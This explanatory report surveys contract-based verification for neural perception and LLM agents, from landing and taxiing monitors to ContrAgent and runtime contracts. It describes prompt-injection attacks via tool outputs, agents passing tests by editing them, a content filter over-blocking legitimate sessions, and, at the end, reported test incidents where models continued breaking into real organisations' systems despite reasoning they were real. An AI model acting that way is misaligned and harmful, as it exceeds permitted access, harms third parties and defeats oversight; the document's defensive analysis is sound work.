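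One application is a camera-based landing system, meant for airports without expensive instrument landing equipment. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, 120 metres up, and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abort the approach.

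Ambient light varied from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the sun's angle to the runway varied over about 40 degrees. After 12 rounds, the algorithm produced a contract that kept the aircraft inside the boxes under some of these conditions. The contract contained 92.4 percent of about 40,000 sampled estimates, and the researchers conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that the true share is at least 90 percent. Their formula assumes the contract was fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many samples, this probably makes little difference.

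The 90 percent applies to single estimates, but the safety proof covers a landing only if every estimate in it conforms. In 30 simulated landings, the system made about 30,000 estimates, and 98.6 percent conformed. The other 410 averaged nearly 14 per landing, so the proof covered hardly any of the landings unless the bad estimates were bunched in a few. All 30 landings still stayed inside the boxes, probably because one bad estimate has little time to push an aircraft off course. But 30 successes show only that the failure rate is at most about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

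The images came from a simulator. Li and colleagues say they also analysed fog and rain, but publish results only for light and sun. They acknowledge that the conformance figure makes sense only if the mix of states and conditions in use matches the mix they sampled. The requirement concerns only the aircraft's own path, so a simulated landing on a parked truck would count as a success.

### The operational design domain

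The lighting conditions that remained after the search form an operational design domain for the landing system. For a whole car, the domain might be motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres an hour. In a contract, the domain is the part of the assumption that concerns the outside world. If the car's domain is wider than the network's, another component has to handle the conditions that the network's domain leaves out, as the code around the take-off model did.

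Developers usually write the domain first, as a list of ranges, and then test the network inside it. The landing study instead derived the domain from the safety requirement and found that the acceptable light levels depended on the sun's angle, so a simple list of ranges could not describe it. The system performed poorly when ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also failed in nearly normal light, between 0.95 and 1.1, when the sun's angle was between about 14 and 23 degrees, because glare hid the points on the runway. At the same sun angles, however, it worked in dimmer light, between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun compensated for the low ambient light.

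A domain with separate ranges for light and the sun's angle would have to either include the glare or exclude usable conditions. For example, limiting the sun's angle to below 14 degrees would exclude dim conditions in which the system works.

A domain is useful only if something other than the network can check its conditions. A light meter can measure ambient light, and a clock and a compass are enough to work out where the sun is. No instrument can check whether the pedestrians ahead resemble those in the training images. Checking also fails for conditions that nobody listed, like the ice on the wings in the take-off example.

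### Correcting estimates on the road

While a car is driving, its true state is unknown, so a program cannot check whether an estimate lies in M(x). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, invert the contract by working out, for each estimate, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were true. If the camera estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 22.

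They trained a small neural network to produce these sets, using 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving. They then simulated 54 drives behind another car, one for each combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect estimates, all 54 were safe. With two widely used networks supplying the estimates, only the nine drives in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and these 33 took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect estimates.

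The researchers deliberately chose five extreme kinds of weather, so the 45 failures out of 54 don't measure how well these networks do on ordinary roads. They prove that the corrected car is safe if the set always contains the true state. The set contained it 91.2 percent of the time on data kept out of training, and they trace all 12 remaining failures to sets that left it out. That may be only part of the explanation, because nine of the 12 happened with the same controller, while another controller completed every drive on the same roads in the same weather.

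The proof also needs an ordering of states by risk, such that any action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky one. Braking fits this well, because braking hard enough for a car 22 metres ahead is also enough for one at 35. Steering doesn't fit, because the safe action in a riskier state can be unsafe in a less risky one. If a car could be either 1 metre left of the lane's centre or 0.9 metres right of it, acting on the riskier possibility means steering right, which could take the car out of the lane if it is actually on the right.

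### Working backwards from the safety requirement

A perception contract can forbid harmless errors. If the tank is at 50 and the camera reports 10, the error breaks the 15-point contract, but the tank floods only if later estimates are also wrong. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) look for the *weakest assumption*, the loosest condition on the network that still keeps the system safe. Within their model, the system is safe if and only if the network meets this condition.

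They first check that the controller is safe with perfect estimates, which exposes any faults in the controller itself. Next they let the estimates take any value, and a program finds every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. The weakest assumption allows all the other sequences. Because the analysis leaves out the camera and the network, its result applies to any network in any weather.

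Their example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The distance must stay within 8 metres and the angle within 35 degrees. In the simplest version, the researchers divide each quantity into three bands, which gives nine possible estimates.

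Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing further right. Three of the nine estimates are then acceptable, because all three make the controller turn left. The network may report that the aircraft is near the line, or that it is pointing straight ahead, but not both.

The weakest assumption is also small. With nine possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, and the program that checks the assumption needs seven states. With 303 estimates, these figures grow to 92,709 and 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

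Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, so the researchers propose a runtime monitor, a program that checks each new estimate and aborts if the sequence of estimates could lead to a violation. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, but it doesn't need it, because the starting position is known and the model gives the exact result of every command. In the coarse model, one wrong estimate at the start can send the aircraft from the centre to the right-hand band, pointing right. The monitor then accepts only estimates that cause a left turn.

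The guarantee is not probabilistic, but it depends on that model of movement. A gust of wind or a worn tyre could move the real aircraft away from the position the model predicts, and the monitor would not detect the difference. The analysis also does not cover obstacles such as a baggage cart on the taxiway, since the two safety requirements concern only position and heading.

The monitor also aborts often. The researchers used 11,108 images to estimate how often TaxiNet confuses each band with another, and calculated the chance that the monitor has aborted by a given time. For both networks they tried, that chance approaches 100 percent on long runs, though more slowly for the more accurate network.

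### Detection rates and simulated drives

With statistical contracts, engineers assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and work out how often the whole system fails. In *Pacti*, Incer and his co-authors use the quotient, the operation that derives a contract for a missing component, to find the detection rate a self-driving car needs at a pedestrian crossing. The detection rate is the share of pedestrians that the network recognises as pedestrians.

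They want the car to behave safely with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10. They calculate that the controller achieves a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622 if the detection rate r is at least 0.6. Setting the second expression to at least the first gives

r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

| Distance d | Required probability of safe behaviour | Required detection rate |
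|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% |
| 3 | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% (the controller's minimum) |

A team building the detector can test against these rates without knowing how the controller works. The numbers are only illustrative, since a car that may behave unsafely at one crossing in nine is unfit for the road. Requiring a 99 percent probability of safe behaviour would not work with this controller contract, because the detection rate would have to be 102 percent.

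The controller's figure comes from a model that treats each detection as an independent draw from the network's error rates. If a network misses 5 percent of pedestrians at random in each image, the chance that it misses the same person five times in a row is about 3 in 10 million. That chance rises to 5 percent for a randomly chosen pedestrian if the network always misses the same 5 percent of people, perhaps those in wheelchairs. Both networks have the same detection rate and meet the same contract.

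ScenicProver avoids that problem by evaluating whole simulated drives. In the braking example described earlier, the car must stay more than 5 metres behind the one ahead, and neither car goes faster than 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h). The proof covers the 35 percent of sampled scenes in which the radar and laser makers' assumptions both hold, so the tool counts those as passes and simulates only the rest. After eight hours, it established with 99.8 percent confidence that at least 94.59 percent of drives are safe, compared with 91.55 percent from testing the whole system without the proofs. The combined method gave a better bound after fifteen minutes than testing alone did after eight hours.

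In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. Neither method found a failure in eight hours, but the combined method recorded 3,718 passes to the other's 1,752 because it also counted proved scenes. Its bound was 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent for the other, both with 99.9 percent confidence.

Vin and colleagues simulated the camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, so no neural network processed an image and these percentages are not evidence about real cameras. They also assumed that the sensor makers' guarantees hold and that the brakes work as specified at least 99 percent of the time. The study is evidence for the method of combining proofs with tests, but anyone applying the method to a real network would have to replace those assumptions with measurements.

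### How conservative the methods are

A conservative method rejects systems that are in fact safe. Applied to the tank, the methods would ask different things of the same camera:

| Method | Requirement on the camera |
|---|---|
| Perception contract | every estimate is within 15 points of the true level |
| Weakest assumption | the estimates close the valve before the tank is full |
| Statistical contract | the estimates let the tank overflow on at most, say, 1 filling in 1,000 |

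Perception contracts could be very conservative, because the proof allows for the worst permitted estimate at every step, but in the landing study they were fairly accurate. Eight of ten simulated landings failed in the lighting conditions that the algorithm had discarded. In a similar study of a drone flying through gates in fog and poor light, 19 of 20 flights failed in discarded conditions. The proof was too optimistic in one respect, because it ignored estimates outside the contract.

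The weakest assumption accepts every network that is safe in the model, so it is the least conservative requirement. The monitor built from it is the most conservative, however, because it must abort whenever the estimates could lead to a violation, even if the aircraft is in no danger. The monitor could abort less often if it had access to the true position, perhaps from a second sensor.

Statistical bounds are only slightly conservative for the sampled conditions. In ScenicProver's braking example, the system's distance estimates stayed accurate throughout 96.4 percent of the sampled drives, and the corresponding bound was 95.6 percent. These bounds guarantee nothing if the conditions change, whereas the taxiing analysis doesn't depend on how often any condition occurs.

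The methods can also be combined. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest testing a network against the estimates that are acceptable in each state, so that only unacceptable estimates count as errors. Their published error rates for TaxiNet show that when the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, the network gets both bands correct in 31 percent of images, but its estimate is acceptable in 74 percent. In the remaining 26 percent, the controller does not turn left, and in the coarse model the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far at the next step.

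## Contracts for language models and their tools

Engineers can check a network's estimate of a water level with a dipstick, but they can't write a perception contract for a language model's advice on whether to order more water because they have no comparable instrument to check it. Tool calls are easier to constrain because each has a fixed structure and the scaffold receives it before the tool runs. They are also the only way a model can change anything outside the conversation, except by influencing the people who read its replies. Researchers who write contracts for language models have therefore concentrated on tool calls.

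### What a tool call already specifies

Developers describe each tool to the model with a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema for its inputs. Suppose the office block's assistant has a tool that orders water, and the schema requires a whole number for the amount and a date for the delivery. If the model enters "plenty" as the amount, the scaffold can reject the call before placing an order. Some suppliers of language models also offer *structured output*, which prevents the model from generating fragments of text that would break a given schema. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives tool makers a common way to publish names, descriptions and schemas, so that one assistant can use tools from many sources.

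For the ordering tool, these specifications settle the format of a call, and a schema can also limit the range of the amount. They leave four other matters open. Every call in this table fits the schema:

| Matter left open | The call | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 5,000, to arrive on Friday | the model means litres, but the tool orders cubic metres |
| Side effects | the same order again, after a slow reply | the tool places a second order |
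| Order | an order placed before reading the tank | the delivery does not fit |
| Authority | an order that a supplier's email told the assistant to place | nobody in the building wanted it |

The thruster file that misled the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter had the first of these faults, a valid number in the wrong unit. A tool's plain-language description could cover all four matters, but only the model reads it, not the program that checks calls against schemas. The protocol also lets makers attach hints, for example that a tool only reads data, but these are the makers' claims and do not verify what the tool does.

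### Integration faults in practice

In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a vector database, which finds stored passages similar in meaning to a question. They read over 3,000 issue reports, confirmed 320 of them as defects, and then searched all the applications for defects of the same kinds. They found 546 defects of 18 kinds, and 77 of the applications had more than three kinds. The table shows five of the most instructive kinds.

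| Defect | Applications affected |
|---|---|
| The prompt can exceed the model's length limit | 85 |
| Nothing checks the format of the model's input | 83 |
| The prompt gives the model unclear context | 77 |
| The application manages the conversation's history badly | 44 |
| The model's output does not fit the program that reads it | 26 |

The length limit is an ordinary assumption about the model's input, and one line of code can check it. Developers left it unchecked in 85 applications, which suggests that simple contracts would have prevented many defects. The models of early 2024 had short limits by later standards, so the share of applications with this defect may be lower now. *LIDL* (2026) still lists wrong tool parameters and mismatched output schemas among the typical integration defects of such software.

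Unclear context is a different sort of fault. The chatbot ChatIQ found the right email about a work meeting, then told the user the meeting would also cover an annual gathering and staff training, neither of which the email mentioned. Shao and colleagues treat a fault as an integration failure if developers could reduce it by changing only how the components interact, and a clearer instruction in the prompt would make such inventions rarer. But no schema can express "say only what the email says", and a clearer prompt does not guarantee that the model will comply. The fault is also a doubtful case of interaction failure, because no specification required the model to be truthful.

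Systems of several language models have more boundaries where something can go wrong. Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of such systems into 14 modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, across more than 200 recorded runs, 42 percent of failures were faults in the specification, 37 percent were misalignment between agents, and 21 percent were failures to verify the result. These shares appear to come from an early version of Cemri and colleagues' work. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their collection has since grown to 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks, labeled by a language model. *Maat* (2026) warns that the latest percentages differ from earlier ones.

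Cemri and colleagues do not expect better models to remove these failures. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare such systems to organisations, which can fail badly because of poor structure even when their members are capable. *Maat* attaches contracts to the handoffs between agents. Its checks test whether required fields are present, whether an agent has kept to its declared role, and whether details stay consistent between handoffs. *Maat* claims that these checks correspond to some of the 14 failure modes, but not that they prevent them.

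Which failures can occur also depends on how the system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private memory and may work for different people. Three of the 14 failure modes listed by Cemri and colleagues, including loss of the shared conversation history, cannot arise there. Other failures arise that are not on their list, such as "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability", which concern how agents find each other. Contracts written from the older list would not cover these failures.

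### How ContrAgent checks a sequence of calls

The program ContrAgent addresses order and authority, two of the matters that schemas leave open. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses Benveniste and colleagues' set-based definition of a contract. The component is an *agent*, a language model in a scaffold that lets it act through tools. Its behaviours are the sequences of tool calls it can make. Everything else, including the tools, the user and any other agents, is the environment.

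An engineer starts with *predicates*, yes-or-no questions that a program can answer from the record of a session, such as whether the agent is calling the refund tool, whether the amount is at most 42, or whether the caller holds a certain permission. The engineer then joins the predicates with temporal logic operators for "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to write formulas such as "no refund until an approval". An assumption may use only predicates that the environment decides, such as those about the content of a tool's reply. A guarantee may also use predicates that the agent decides.

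ContrAgent turns each formula into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as calls arrive. The automaton for "no refund until an approval" needs only three states: waiting, approved and broken. An approval moves it from waiting to approved, and a refund moves it from waiting to broken. Once it reaches approved or broken, it stays there. The state summarises everything relevant in the session so far, so checking a call takes no more work in a long session than in a short one. The check uses no language model, so the same session always gets the same result.

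In Xiao and colleagues' worked example, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits a refund to $42. The agent has an approval and proposes a refund of $50. The predicate for a refund call is true and the predicate for an amount of at most 42 is false, a violation that no later call can repair. ContrAgent rejects the call before the tool runs, deletes it from the record, and sends the agent a message that identifies the contract. The agent can then propose a smaller refund.

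That contract assumes nothing about the environment. The table shows how ContrAgent would judge several sessions if the contract instead assumed that the company's policy service returns valid authorisations.

| Session | Assumption | Guarantee | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, then a refund of $30 | holds | kept | nobody |
| Approval, then a proposed refund of $50 | holds | broken | the agent |
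| A proposed refund of $30 before any approval | holds | broken | the agent |
| The session ends without an approval | holds | broken at the end | the agent |
| The policy service returns an invalid authorisation | broken | not judged | the environment |

ContrAgent intervenes when either the agent or the policy service is at fault, but it reports the two cases separately, so the company knows which one to examine. Meyer's preconditions and postconditions divided blame between caller and routine in the same way.

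The separation works less well when people use ContrAgent to score finished sessions. Suppose a recorded agent breaks its guarantee by refunding $50, and the policy service returns an invalid authorisation ten steps later. A live check would have stopped the refund, because the assumption still held at that point. The rule for finished sessions clears the agent of blame, because the assumption is false for the session as a whole. The one-step offset in Abadi and Lamport's contracts prevents this error.

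An agent can breach some guarantees by doing nothing, as with "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation". ContrAgent keeps such a guarantee pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a breach if the agent still does not act.

Xiao and colleagues had a language model draft formulas from policy documents, and people reviewed the drafts with the help of English translations of the formulas. The program also looks for contracts that conflict, as AGREE did for the flight control computer, but it cannot detect that a rule is missing. For example, the $42 limit applies to each call, so an agent could pay one customer $42 twice unless the engineer also limits the number of refunds, which ContrAgent can count.

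Xiao and colleagues leave composition for future work. They write contracts for the agent but not for its tools, so comparing contracts would not reveal that the tool reporting the tank's level may return an old reading. An engineer would have to think of adding the assumption that each reply contains the time of measurement.

### ContrAgent on four benchmarks

Two of the three researchers, Xiao and Liu, list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source software. The researchers tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and hotels. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

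| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Prompts and second models also prevented most forbidden actions, but they stopped many permitted ones. The prompt did worst on procedures with ten or more rules, where the prompted agent completed 18 percent of permitted tasks and the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, followed the prompted procedure on only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, but the figure stayed at 98 percent with ContrAgent.

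SOPBench suits this method because its procedures are graphs of conditions with numerical thresholds, which are easy to convert into formulas. Most companies instead write their policies in ordinary prose.

The same contracts did worse when Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench sessions from 23 models. They caught only about 75 percent of the unsafe sessions, and 55 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the live test, that model blocked 32 percent of forbidden tasks on its own and 98 percent with the contracts. If the contracts had caught only 55 percent of the tasks it failed to block, the total would have been about 69 percent. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in what the contracts cover, but this does not explain why the contracts did so much better live. In the replays, the contracts rarely blocked safe sessions, with an error rate below 1 percent for 19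 of the 23 models.

The AgentDojo benchmark tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email. For this benchmark, ContrAgent marks a value as untrusted if it first appeared in a tool's output and the user did not mention it. It blocks calls with side effects if their target is untrusted and not on the list of legitimate targets for the task. For example, if a supplier's email contains an instruction to forward invoices to a new address, ContrAgent marks the address as untrusted and blocks the call.

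Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent and wrongly interfered with 0.8 percent of harmless tasks. Of the attacks that it missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it told the user. In the remaining 18 percent, the agent made a harmful call that the contract allowed because its values were legitimate.

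Xiao and colleagues got these figures by running the checks over recorded sessions up to the first blocked call, so they do not know whether an agent would have recovered and finished the task, or tried something worse. ContrAgent also took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own record of what each task should change. A company would have to get that list from another source. A second version, which learned its contracts from the recorded attacks, reached 1.7 percent, but Xiao and colleagues scored it on those same attacks and call the result a diagnostic.

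On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour, ContrAgent flagged 87 percent of the unsafe sessions, and 97 percent of the sessions it flagged were unsafe. Xiao and colleagues say that it missed the others because they involve meaning rather than procedure, which a check on tool calls cannot detect.

The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, scores customer-service agents only by the final state of a database. Xiao and colleagues added 37 rules from the written policies and measured the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all four attempts without breaking any rule. Under the original scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was 25 to 60 percent, depending on the area. Counting rule violations reduced it to 0 in all three areas.

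One formatting rule produced that result. The policies forbid an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97 to 99 percent of its successful sessions. If it obeys the rule in 3 percent of sessions, independently, the chance that it does so four times in a row is less than one in a million. A score that requires every rule to be followed in every session gives this rule as much weight as one against unauthorised payments. Without the formatting rule, the three scores rise to 59, 26 and 19 percent, closer to the original 60, 36 and 25.

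A more serious violation occurred in the telecoms tasks, where o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46 percent of its successful sessions. All four models in this test date from 2025, and newer models may break fewer rules. In the SOPBench recordings, the GPT-5 sample contained 14 unsafe sessions and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet sample contained 417, so there are fewer violations for a contract to catch when the model is stronger.

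### Agent Behavioral Contracts

ContrAgent reaches a definite verdict on each rule. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, argues that this is too strict for a component whose output varies randomly. His contracts contain preconditions, rules about the agent's state, rules about its actions, and ways of recovering from a breach. He divides the rules into hard ones, such as never revealing personal data, and soft ones, such as keeping a professional tone.

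An agent satisfies a contract at level (p, δ, k) if two statements about its sessions are true:

- With probability at least p, it keeps every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose there are ten soft rules, p is 0.95, δ is 0.1 and k is 3. The agent may break one soft rule at any given time. If it breaks two at once, it must correct at least one within three steps. It must meet these conditions throughout at least 95 percent of sessions.

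An agent is more likely to satisfy its contract over a long task if the contract allows it to recover from breaches. Without this allowance, an agent that complies at 99 percent of steps has a 37 percent chance of complying at all of 100 independent steps. If recovery is allowed and the agent corrects 95 percent of its breaches in time, its chance of satisfying the contract is, by the sum bound, at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95 percent. Recovery helps with tone, which the agent can correct in its next message, but not with a payment to the wrong account.

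Bhardwaj also gives a bound on *drift*, the gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from its specification. In his model, drift D increases at a steady rate α, while enforcement reduces it at a rate γD, with random noise added. Drift settles around D = α/γ, where the increase and the reduction balance. If α is 0.02 per step and γ is 0.2, drift averages 0.1.

The mathematics is standard, but it doesn't show that agents behave like the model. Bhardwaj's main condition, that γ should exceed α, ensures only that average drift is below 1, and his drift score can never exceed 1 anyway. In sessions of 12 turns, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.08 for eight turns and then rose to 0.17, which is not what one would expect of a settled process. He has no drift scores for agents without contracts, so the experiment can't show that contracts reduced drift.

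He goes further than Xiao and colleagues on composition. When one agent passes its work to another, he keeps the usual check that the first agent's guarantee satisfies the second's assumption. He adds that the first agent's recovery must leave a state the second can accept, a sensible condition that ordinary contracts lack. He also requires that the second agent's rules not forbid any action that the first agent's rules allow. A team that lets its payment agent pay invoices but forbids its reporting agent to do so would violate this last condition, although separating permissions in this way is good practice.

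If five agents each satisfy their contracts 95 percent of the time and each of the four handoffs works 98 percent of the time, Bhardwaj's formula gives about 71 percent for the chain. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that failures are independent, so he suggests a version of the sum bound for agents that share a language model.

His experiments cover 1,980 sessions with up to seven models, all on ten financial advice tasks. In the main comparison, half the agents saw the contract's rules in the prompt and had a monitor that asked them to correct soft breaches. The other half saw no rules. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, judged both groups' replies.

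| Average over seven models | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules kept | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Soft rules kept | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Soft breaches per session | 6.15 | 0.10 |

Bhardwaj interprets the last two rows as a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. But he also reports that the same evaluator scored both groups on the same rules and found almost no soft breaches in the group without contracts. So either the agents with contracts behaved worse, perhaps because the rules distracted them, or the two groups were not evaluated in the same way. Neither explanation supports the claim that contracts improved soft behaviour. The small gain on hard rules came mainly from two models, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6.

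Bhardwaj, a manager at Accenture, is the sole author. He has a patent pending and withholds parts of the implementation. He acknowledges that the evaluator needs other software to supply facts such as whether a reply contains personal data, and that by default his program reports soft breaches without correcting them.

Bhardwaj's project also had a failure caused by two safety measures interacting. The contract's rules, which he put into the prompt, contained words such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints". The hosting platform's content filter reacted to the accumulated text and blocked 40 to 60 percent of legitimate advice sessions, even though the filter and the contract each worked as intended. Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and reworded the rules.

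### Actions and judgement

The central objection to contracts for language models is that they specify actions but not how good the model's judgement must be, although judgement is the reason for using a language model at all. Suppose a customer asks for $30 back for a lamp that he broke himself, and the agent grants the refund. If it obtains an approval, stays under $42 and sends a confirmation, it keeps every rule in the refund contract but still makes a bad decision.

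The test results support the objection. ContrAgent missed attacks that worked through the agent's words, and recognizing the unsafe records it missed on R-Judge required understanding their meaning. On τ²-bench it left out the policy rules that depend on facts in the database, because a tool call's name, arguments and position in the sequence don't reveal those facts. Formulas over tool calls also can't check whether a plan matches the caregiver's wishes, which Bensalem and colleagues need.

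Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, accept the limit but defend the approach. They want the scaffold to block dangerous actions and to refuse to accept a task as finished until there is evidence that a program can check. For a software repair, the evidence might be a record showing that the developers' tests pass. For work with no checkable standard, such as a poem, they propose a contract that "only gates *effect*, not thought". It would apply when the agent calls the tool that sends the poem, and would cover the recipient, the attachments and a person's approval, but not the writing.

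They surveyed 52 incidents between 2016 and January 2026 and judged that controls outside the model would have prevented 40 of them and limited another 11. They advocate such controls, made these judgements in hindsight, and do not claim causal proof for each case. Their survey of 12 agent systems relies on public documentation and is easier to check. Eleven of the systems record what their tools return, but only two document a gate that requires evidence before accepting a task, and one of those is a benchmark.

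*Bounded Loops* (2026) develops the idea of checking results. Meyer's contracts bind a routine whose behaviour programmers can in principle know, but nobody can assume much about an agent. Its contract should therefore consist of a postcondition, judged by something the agent cannot reach. Otherwise, the agent could pass tests by editing them. *Bounded Loops* adds that the check is hand-written code for results of any shape, so developers also have to measure how often it is wrong.

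Checking results captures some of a programmer's judgement, because a bad repair will usually fail a test. But tests cover only a sample of what the developers want. Ng and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8 percent of apparently correct repairs on a coding benchmark failed when researchers ran more of the developers' own tests. Their proposal for legal work has a larger gap. A lookup would have caught the six cases that a language model invented and a New York lawyer submitted, but it would accept a real case that is irrelevant to the argument.

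Sending the remaining decisions to a person still leaves the criteria for making them unspecified. Having a person decide helps if they know something the agent does not, such as that the customer broke the lamp.

The objection is therefore correct, but the contracts are still useful. Contracts for aircraft have the same limitation, since the bound on actuator signals that Backes and colleagues proved does not ensure that an aircraft handles well. A contract can also limit the cost of bad judgement. If an agent can issue at most two refunds per session, each of at most $42, its refunds can't exceed $84 a session, however badly it reasons. Such limits work best where a program can count the harm, and they do little for an assistant whose main output is advice.

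The agent's judgement can have its own contract if the company accepts a probabilistic one, for example that at least 95 percent of refunds go to customers who are entitled to them. If staff reviewed a random sample of 60 past refunds and found no mistakes, that would support the figure with 95 percent confidence. The contract would need the assumption that later customers resemble those in the sample. That assumption would soon become false if customers learned that the agent pays for broken lamps and changed their claims to match.

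## What a component does when its assumption is false

Once customers learn that the refund agent pays for broken lamps, the assumption in its contract becomes false, and the contract no longer requires anything of the agent. Similarly, the speed sensor may output random numbers at 95 °C and still satisfy its contract.

### Who should deal with a broken assumption

Bertrand Meyer defended a routine's freedom to do anything when a caller breaks its precondition. In the interview *Failure, Preconditions, and Reuse*, Venners (2004) suggested to him that the routine should instead raise a specified exception (an error signal that interrupts the program), so that its behaviour is defined in every case. Meyer answered that the caller can read the precondition and test it before the call, which is simpler than catching an exception afterwards. Many programmers never look up which exceptions a routine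 can raise, so the signal may travel up to a part of the program that has no information about what went wrong.

Meyer also pointed out that Venners was proposing a longer specification, not a different theory. In contract terms, Venners's routine assumes nothing and guarantees either the right answer or an exception.

Meyer's argument works when a caller can test the precondition and decide not to call, for example by checking that y isn't zero before dividing x by y. A car can't avoid cold weather, so the designer of its brakes needs to know what the speed sensor does at −45 °C.

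Meyer accepted that a running system needs some response to a broken contract. One option is to stop the system, fix the bug and restart, which he thought reasonable for many systems but not for a telephone network handling millions of calls. The other is to log the problem, restore a clean state, and either try again or report failure to the caller.

### A second contract for abnormal conditions

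Engineers can also write a second contract that assumes less and guarantees less, as Rushby proposed for aircraft components. The water tank's controller could have these two:

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | the valve works, the inflow adds at most 1 percent every ten seconds, and readings are at most five seconds old | the valve closes when the level reaches 80 percent |
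| Abnormal | the valve works, and the inflow adds at most 1 percent every ten seconds | the level never passes 87 percent |

A timer is enough to meet the abnormal contract. Filling the tank from 39 to 80 percent takes 410 seconds, or just under seven minutes. If the controller always closes the valve after eight minutes and keeps it closed until someone resets it, the level can rise by at most 48 points, from 39 to 87.

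Unlike the five-second rule, the timer works even if the readings continue after the sensor loses the water. A buyer gives up no guarantees by accepting both contracts, because their conjunction refines the normal one. But the abnormal contract has its own assumption, and a stuck valve would still flood the basement.

### Three incidents in tests of language models

A timer can limit how long a valve stays open without any information about the tank. An abnormal contract is much harder to write for a language model that acts through a computer, because the model may have to work out from what it reads that its assumption is false.

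On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the company's own account. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information. Anthropic wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards on its public models. The security firm Irregular supplied the test environments.

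According to its prompt, each model was in a simulation and had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two firms had left access open, and neither firm knew. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, the earliest in April. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed.

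If each firm did what it thought the two had agreed, this was an interaction failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Irregular had not finished its investigation at the time, so the account comes from only one side.

During the runs, the models saw more and more evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic compared their responses using the reasoning each model wrote before acting.

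Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its target, a fictional company, and found a real company with the same name. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It continued the attack in all four and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. When outside machines began to install the package, it took them to be a scripted part of the exercise.

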